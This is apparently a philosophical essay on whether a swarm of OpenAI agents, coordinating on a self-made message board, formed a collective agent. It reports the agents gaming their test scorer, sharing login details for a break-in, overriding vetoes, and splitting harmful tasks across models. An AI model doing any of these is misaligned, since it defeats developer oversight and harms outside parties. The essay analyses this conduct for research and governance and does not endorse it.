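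The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. METR estimates that the new agent sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. It was not a main coordinator of the break-in.

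Agents also developed shared markers. An "owner" was responsible for a job or a file, HOLD was a request for others to wait, and STOP and VETO were meant to halt or block an action. In one team, only the owner was supposed to write to a shared store. When a file disappeared from the store and the owner did not answer, a teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case. The teammate then announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

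The system often worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote one another's work.

Some agents agreed to carry out experiments that might show how the scoring worked but could ruin their own runs. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours, until another urged it to "please honor commit". Its reasoning suggests that it then went ahead.

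### More than an aggregate, less than a corporate agent

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) calls this collective "the Board" and describes it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Nobody designed the Board, it outlasted individual members, it had different roles, and its members treated its rules as reasons to act. Grinbaum calls this last feature self-transcendence, meaning that the agents together produced an order that then constrained each of them. For example, a newcomer that found a HOLD marker on a file had a reason to wait, even though agents like itself had invented the marker.

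The Board falls short of a corporate agent because it had no stable membership, no unified way of making decisions and no way for anyone to hold it responsible. Grinbaum compares its independence from its members to that of queues and markets. The comparison supports the claim that the Board was more than a sum of separate agents, but it does little to show that the Board had goals, since people in a queue have to wait their turn even though the queue itself has no goals.

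Grinbaum also warns that people telling the story supply a protagonist after the fact. News reports soon described a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "new boss" assigning jobs. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, casts the founder of the board as Philip of Macedon and its successor as Alexander the Great. Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents' logs contain no such founding act. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task, and a less popular board was already running.

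Grinbaum does not think that reporters invented the collective, but warns that once people blame "the Board", they pay less attention to whoever designed and supervised the agents. An interpretivist has another reason for caution. If she attributes desires to the Board to fit a story she already knows, she can predict no more than if she said that the lectern wants to stay where it is.

### What the members' tasks leave out

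An agent's official task would lead us to expect it to work alone, so the tasks by themselves do not predict the board. But we can predict a good deal from which agents had hopeless tasks. In its own report, OpenAI notes that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

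times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. During training, some agents had occasionally set up improvised channels, which the training reinforced. The sentence "Agents like these look for one another's help when they are stuck" describes this behaviour briefly without mentioning a group goal.

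It is less clear that such a description predicts the break-in. METR had AI models classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
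| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most of these agents apparently had a reason of their own, like Searle's runners in the rain. But METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they are based on what the agents wrote while reasoning. Grinbaum treats such writing as a record of the reasons agents gave, which may not be what caused their behaviour. An agent that writes "We should obey collective" may be repeating a phrase that fits the situation.

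The volunteers seem to be better evidence of a group goal, since they risked failing their own tasks. But a little concern for others might be enough to explain them. Suppose an agent has probability s of passing its own task, which the experiment would reduce to zero. The experiment would raise the chances of N other agents by d each, and the agent gives another's success w times the weight of its own. It should volunteer if

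w × N × d > s.

If w is 0.02, N is 300 and d is 0.01 (all invented figures), the left side is 0.06. An agent with a 1% chance of passing would volunteer, and one with a 30% chance would refuse.

This fits much of what METR describes. Many volunteers were nearly out of budget or thought that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen a forbidden answer. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own experiment when it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. An interpreter who thought the group's goal always came first would have wrongly expected that agent to go ahead.

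### Could the board keep its story straight?

List and Pettit require a group agent's attitudes to fit the evidence and one another, and the board did reasonably well by this standard on some questions. When sandboxes began to restart unexpectedly, agents first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the idea as others reported counterexamples. One agent confidently predicted the time of the next restarts, and others corrected it when no restarts came at that time. But agents kept believing in a strict scorer, and hundreds of them planned their work around it.

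The board's scruples were harder to reconcile with one another. One agent asked for consent before emailing a researcher to request access to some data. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. But the agent that vetoed it had already found and shared login details for the break-in. An interpreter who took the veto as the board's view of how to deal with outsiders would have predicted the board's behaviour badly. The members also disagreed about the break-in. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes an agent that called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join.

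Vetoes can keep a group consistent if its members read every proposal. Suppose one agent proposes p, another proposes q, and a third proposes "not both". If any member can block a proposal, a consistent member who reads all three will veto at least one. But the board had tens of thousands of messages, so no agent could read everything, and silence often counted as consent. All three proposals could therefore stand even if no agent would have accepted them together.

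The agents did repair some of their procedures. On 13 July, one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began cryptographically signing important messages so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. Like a firm that changes its sales promises after customers complain, the board could fix a problem that got in its way. But a signature only identifies who gave an instruction, so two signed instructions can still conflict.

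### When the coordinators disappeared

Several projects outlasted the agents that began them. In one, a few agents tried an experiment on 9 July to find out how the scoring worked, but interest then faded. The founder's successor revived the project and appointed new owners, who recruited volunteers. Attempts on 10 July failed. The next day, a volunteer ran an experiment that several other agents had helped prepare, and it revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

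At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, and METR could not determine why. The eleven agents that METR identified as the break-in's main coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Work on the break-in fell sharply, but a new coordinator was active by 13 July and some other projects continued.

This was close to an experiment that removes a team's coordinator halfway through, but it removed many ordinary members too. Fewer agents would have produced less activity whether or not the group had a goal. The agents had also failed to learn what they wanted to know about the scorer from the break-in, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The decline therefore does not show that the project depended on its coordinators.

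Agents began leaving one another notes in May. OpenAI unknowingly erased their board in early July while repairing the shared service, and new boards appeared on 8 July. This may not show that the group survived the loss of its board, because agents could have started the new ones independently. The founder of the main new board did not know that agents had started another a few hours earlier. Von Arx and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts on a German volunteer wiki, apparently by a different swarm of OpenAI agents. Even on the main board, two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

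Similar models with similar training may keep producing the same idea, so a new board does not necessarily mean that the old group has returned. But a later set of agents did inherit something from the old group when, after 13 July, they found the old messages and adopted the signatures.

### The experiments nobody ran

METR could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. METR warns that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about and may have made them look better coordinated than they were.

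Other researchers have since varied some of the conditions. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a partial reproduction of the incident, agents contacted others much more often after researchers added a sentence saying the agents had been trained to collaborate. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes a mixed team of models given a shared board and no instructions about staying within the task. One agent turned a limit on the task into a rule for the others. A shared board evidently does not always lead agents to cheat. Neither result shows whether the group in July had a goal of its own.

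Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, test reported causes by rebuilding an incident alongside a control that lacks only the suspected cause. The same approach could help here, in a sealed environment:

- Tell one board, truthfully, that nobody checks how agents got their answers. If the group wants passing scores, its projects for fooling the scorer should stop. If old assignments keep circulating and agents keep carrying them out, the supposed goal no longer predicts what the group does.
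- Make half the tasks solvable partway through. Agents that only wanted to pass should return to their own work. A group with a continuing project should get them to hand over their notes or find replacements.
- Stop only the coordinators, and on another board stop the same number of ordinary members. Comparing the two would separate the loss of leadership from the loss of labour.

### One large agent or a few small ones?

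The project to understand the scorer is the best case for calling the collective an agent. It survived a loss of interest, several failures and changes of owner. Its contributors had different tasks, and a volunteer's run had ended before the results reached the board. You could predict that somebody would resume the project, and that recruiters would look for members with little to lose, by assuming that the board was trying to find out how it would be scored. You could not predict either from the members' tasks. METR also thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the board's milestones alone.

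The best case against collective agency here starts from the fact that little of this applies to all 1,200 agents. They had no agreed list of aims and no reliable way to settle conflicts, and most of those that joined the break-in had reasons of their own. A sceptic can say that the agents wanted to pass, thought their tasks were hopeless and readily helped agents like themselves. This explanation is nearly as short as one that attributes a goal to the board, and it also explains why some agents refused to make sacrifices. This is the redundancy challenge again, and the record is not enough to refute it.

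The spread of the break-in does not require a group goal either. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% within hours of a first success. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats such incidents as epidemics, which can spread through a population that has no goal of its own. In its account, one agent's unsafe decision changes what others do, and repeated exchanges keep the behaviour going.

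Contagion explains the rush to join better than it explains the behaviour of the team that lost its file. That team had a shared plan, a rule about who could act, a precedent for making an exception and an owner that accepted the result. If any group on the board was an agent, it was more likely a small team like this one than the whole collective. To find out, an experimenter would have to give such a team a new obstacle and see whether it kept to its plan, changed it together or split up, with each agent pursuing its own score.

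## Whether agency in degrees makes the objection harmless

The graded reply to the overattribution objection is that agency comes in degrees. On this view, a traffic jam has almost no agency and a company has a good deal, and "the jam is an agent" sounds absurd only because we imagine a jam with as much agency as a person. Someone who accepts this might say that the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were collectively an agent to a small degree, and that the small team that lost its file was one to a greater degree.

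### From light switches to people

Dennett gives this reply a basis by refusing to say when a thermostat would start to have real beliefs as we add abilities to it. But he also warns that knowing how a simple system is organised inside tells us very little about how a person is organised. By the same reasoning, even if a traffic jam and a company are on the same scale, we should not expect studying jams to teach us much about companies.

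The biologist Michael Levin arranges systems from simple to complex by how we can best change what they do. To change what a mechanical clock does, you have to alter its parts. You can reset a thermostat's target, train a dog with rewards and give a person reasons. A traffic jam belongs near the clock, since researchers in Arizona cleared one by changing how a single car drove. A company seems to belong near the person, because you can write to it and explain why it owes you a refund. A sceptic will say, though, that the letter persuades an employee.

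Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, begin with nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, which respond to a stimulus in a fixed way and have hardly any agency. A sponge larva has more, because although it has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. A grain of sand that drifts along the same path is not an agent, because it does not use its own information or resources to get anywhere. An interpretivist could tell the two apart by moving the light and checking which one changes course in response.

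So even a generous scale of agency can exclude some things that move in a regular way. But Chai and Railton allow that an organised group can itself be an agent, as well as consist of agents.

### Several dimensions instead of one

For systems with more agency than a light switch, Chai and Railton doubt that a single scale can measure agency. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning and learning from mistakes, and treat each agent as a point in a space with one axis for each capacity. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) had already listed four signs of increasing agency in algorithms instead of giving a yes-or-no definition: needing few instructions about how to reach a goal, affecting the world directly, acting as if designed for a particular objective, and planning far ahead. *Active Inference* (2026) objects even to ranking AI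 systems by their level of autonomy, because autonomy itself has several dimensions.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: seeking out certain states and maintaining them when something interferes.
- Autonomy: starting to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy: affecting the world without somebody else's help.
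- Planning: making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality: having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

A system can score high on one of these and low on another. A character in a video game may act without prompting, but it affects only a virtual world. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has little efficacy but scores high on everything else.

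Dung uses Dennett's criterion for the minimal kind of goal-directedness, so a system has a goal if attributing one helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. Dung also holds that anything without minimal goals scores zero on the other four dimensions. A robot that moves at random might move and knock things over without help, but it would not be an agent.

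But Dung denies that successful prediction is all there is to agency. A more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires an agent to choose actions by working out their effects and how valuable those effects are. Psychologists test for this in animals by making a reward less valuable. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the food then makes it ill. The rat will keep pressing if it acts from habit, but stop if it was pressing to get the food. We could apply the same test to a company that still compiles a monthly report after the only customer who wanted it has left.

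Under Dung's minimum requirement, a traffic jam has no agency at all, because attributing a desire to it did not help to predict where the cars would be. A defender of the graded reply therefore no longer has to say that a tiny amount of agency is harmless, but now relies on the compression reply to exclude the jam.

### Profiles for regulators and kinds for lawyers

Regulators have a practical reason to want more than a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo driverless car. They warn that regulators who ignore these differences may apply the same rules to a program that follows a fixed workflow and to one that acts independently, making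 the rules needlessly strict for the first or dangerously lax for the second.

For autonomy, they adapt the six-level scale that engineers use for driverless cars. A system at the bottom can act only as its principal (the person or system in charge of it) dictates. Even a team of highly skilled AI coders would be near the bottom if it did whatever its manager said and we counted the manager as an outsider.

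In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) sorts agency into kinds, not degrees. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie calls three of them conventional, three contested and two controversial. A company's legal agency is conventional, but its moral agency is contested. The two controversial kinds are the legal and moral agency of a non-human individual, such as a single AI system.

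The typology does not settle where AI teams belong. A team is collective and non-human, so its legal agency would fall into the same category as a company's, which Fourie calls conventional. But the law lets a company own property and sue in its own name, and it does not treat a team of AI agents that way.

### Ranking a jam, a swarm, a company and an AI team

If agency has several dimensions, "a company has more agency than a jam" may not have a clear meaning. Suppose we score four groups from 0 to 10 on three dimensions: how well the group keeps to a goal despite obstacles, how wide a range of goals it can take up, and how well it carries on without outside instructions. The AI team is a project manager and eight coders who wait for an assignment. All the scores are invented, and the jam's score of 1 for pursuing a goal is generous.

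| | Keeps to a goal | Range of goals | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Bee swarm | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Company | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| AI team | 5 | 8 | 2 |

To get a single figure for each group, we have to decide how much each dimension counts. In the last two columns below, one dimension counts for 60% and the others for 20% each.

| | Equal weights | Mostly range | Mostly independence |
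|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Bee swarm | 6.3 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Company | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| AI team | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

With equal weights, the company ranks first, followed by the swarm, the AI team and the jam. If range matters most, the AI team ranks above the swarm. If independence matters most, the swarm ranks first and the jam ranks above the AI team, because a jam forms without instructions.

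Dung avoids choosing weights by saying that one system definitely has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This settles only two of the six comparisons here. The bee swarm has more agency than the jam, and the company has more than the AI team. If we also apply Dung's minimum requirement and give the jam zero for pursuing a goal, its other scores become zero too, so the company and the AI team also have more agency than the jam. But we still can't say whether the swarm has more agency than the company until somebody specifies what the ranking is for.

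### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even the individual scores depend on choices we make before we measure anything. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. They call the set of choices needed to apply this definition a reference frame.

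The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can fall on either side of the boundary between the person and the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action also depends on which events we include. If we leave out the wrecking ball, we might describe a collapsing wall as acting. We also need some principle to exclude pointless goals, because a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing exactly that. If a system follows one fixed rule, we can call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, or not adaptive because the rule never changes.

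The manager and the eight coders illustrate the problem for groups. If we draw the boundary around all nine, the team divides up its own work, but if we draw it around the coders alone, their plan comes from outside. If we expand the boundary to include the researchers who wrote the prompts, the larger group also sets its own goal.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information from outside, with agency possible only in the highest. This test depends on how a system's parts work and interact, so an interpretivist could use it as evidence of agency but not as her definition of it.

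Her better answer is that something can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger sitting still on a train is motionless relative to the seat and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track, and anyone can check both. Likewise, once we fix a group's boundary and the variables we record, how well a goal predicts the group's behavior is a matter of fact.

But physicists also have equations for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has an equivalent for agency. Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, although they mention predictive usefulness, Dennett's own standard, as a possible way to choose. Without such a standard, a defender cannot guarantee that a jam's agency is tiny, because a critic could pick a frame in which it is not.

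### Who is responsible?

Whether it is harmless to attribute a little agency to something depends on what follows from being an agent. Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has experiences or moral responsibility, while philosophers often mean something more demanding. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, separate basic agency from autonomous and moral agency. If basic agency carries no responsibility, calling a traffic jam a very slight agent does not mean that we can blame it for the delay.

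Most theories of collective responsibility do require something more. Fourie cites the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued that a collective with a decision-making procedure can be morally responsible. Held thought that a random collection of people can be responsible only in special cases, such as when it fails to do something obviously right. Peter French similarly pointed to a company's organisational chart and its rules for turning individuals' decisions into a corporate decision. The jam and the runners in the rain have no such procedure or rules, so they could be responsible only in Held's special cases, however much agency we give them. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez would not hold even the company responsible, because he thinks its actions always originate in its members.

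The law also separates agency from status. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn has legal personhood but cannot sign a contract.

When AI agents cause harm, courts may not need to decide whether the agents form a group agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that people are often liable because they failed to take reasonable care when they owed others a duty of care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, nobody may be liable. Saying that the agents together had a certain amount of agency does not fill this serious gap, because they have no money to pay damages.

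The graded reply would stop being harmless if courts treated agency alone as enough for responsibility. A developer could then argue that a badly supervised group of bots was partly to blame for its own actions, and even a small share of the blame would be worth a lot of money in a large case.

### What do we owe to groups?

Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, start from the fact that we seem to owe organisations some of the things we owe people, but not others. We can owe it to an organisation to keep a promise or show gratitude, but it has no right to life. They imagine an electoral commissioner who receives a complaint from Goldman Sachs that companies still cannot vote.

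It is hard to explain what we owe to organisations by saying that they have less agency than people, since a large bank plans further ahead than most voters and affects the world much more. According to *Group Agents and Moral Status*, we also can't explain it by looking only at the organisation or only at ordinary facts about its members. Lovett and Riedener argue that the explanation is individuals' interest in taking part in successful collective action.

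On that view, we owe a traffic jam nothing, because the drivers have no interest in taking part in it. What we owe a team of AI agents depends on whether the agents, or the people they work for, have such an interest, and we can't find that out by measuring how much agency the team has. Dung separates agency from consciousness, so something could at least conceivably have the highest score on all five dimensions and experience nothing.

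Small amounts of agency could matter if agency alone gave a group moral claims. Suppose the strength of every agent's claim to go on existing were proportional to its agency. If a traffic jam had a thousandth of a person's agency, 10,000 jams would together have as strong a claim as ten people, and a city would have a moral reason to preserve its traffic jams. A defender could answer that we should not add up such small claims, or that only beings with interests have moral claims. Both answers are reasonable, but each adds a condition that has nothing to do with degrees of agency.

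### Emergent goals and safety

Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems may together pursue goals that none of them has individually. They explicitly follow Dennett in attributing a goal whenever that helps predict behavior. In their example, the moderation bots on a social network gradually shift its users' political views, although each bot is only trying to increase engagement or filter out unpopular content. They compare this to termites, since the goal of building a mound may help predict what a colony does but not what any one termite does. As of 2025, they knew of no such case among advanced AI agents.

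A group of AI agents may have a goal without being dangerous. Hammond and colleagues treat a group's goals and its capabilities separately, and worry most about goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which lists eight dimensions of agency, points out that satellite navigation systems are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves. So a researcher who finds that a group has a slight collective goal still has to ask what the goal is and what the group would do if somebody tried to stop it.

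A low score for collective agency doesn't make a group safe either. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refused dangerous requests and a weaker one with fewer restrictions. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code they wanted less than 3% of the time, but together the models produced it 43% of the time. The goal belonged entirely to the person dividing up the work. Similarly, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. That claim is about what such collectives could do, and a collective might outperform any human organisation without having a settled goal of its own.

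### Setting a threshold

A critic will say that if everything scores above zero, the scale no longer separates agents from mere aggregates, which was the point of having a concept of agency. The defender can answer that we often draw lines on continuous scales. Every sound has some loudness, but a council can still set a noise limit for nightclubs. It bases the limit on how much noise keeps the neighbours awake, rather than on a discovery of where real loudness begins.

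*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that treats agency in AI systems as a matter of degree. Chiappetta and Mahari drew on American case law about intent to design it. One part of the test measures whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to divert it. A system that only reacts is at level 0, one that can restate a goal but is easily diverted is at level 1, and one that directs itself across different contexts is at level 4. The levels serve as thresholds for managing risk.

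The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a regulator can estimate from a group's score the probability p that it would find a way around a safeguard. Let C be the cost of acting against a group that would not do so, and L the cost of failing to act against one that would. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

If, to use invented figures again, L is 199 and reading a group's messages costs 1, the regulator should read them whenever p is above 0.5%. If banning a harmless group costs 100, she should ban a group only when p is above about 33%. So if p is 5%, the group is enough of an agent to inspect but not to ban.

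The critic may reply that whether something is an agent now depends on who is asking, which Dennett found intolerable in the case of the thermostat. But the regulator can change the threshold without changing her estimate of what the group would do. The weights are a problem, because two regulators who weight the dimensions differently will disagree about the total even if they agree on every separate score. They would do better to set a threshold on whichever dimension matters for the decision. To decide whether a group might work around a safeguard, they should look at how it responds to obstacles, a test on which a bee swarm would do well. To decide whether anyone can safely make a contract with it, they should ask whether it keeps its commitments, a test the swarm would fail.
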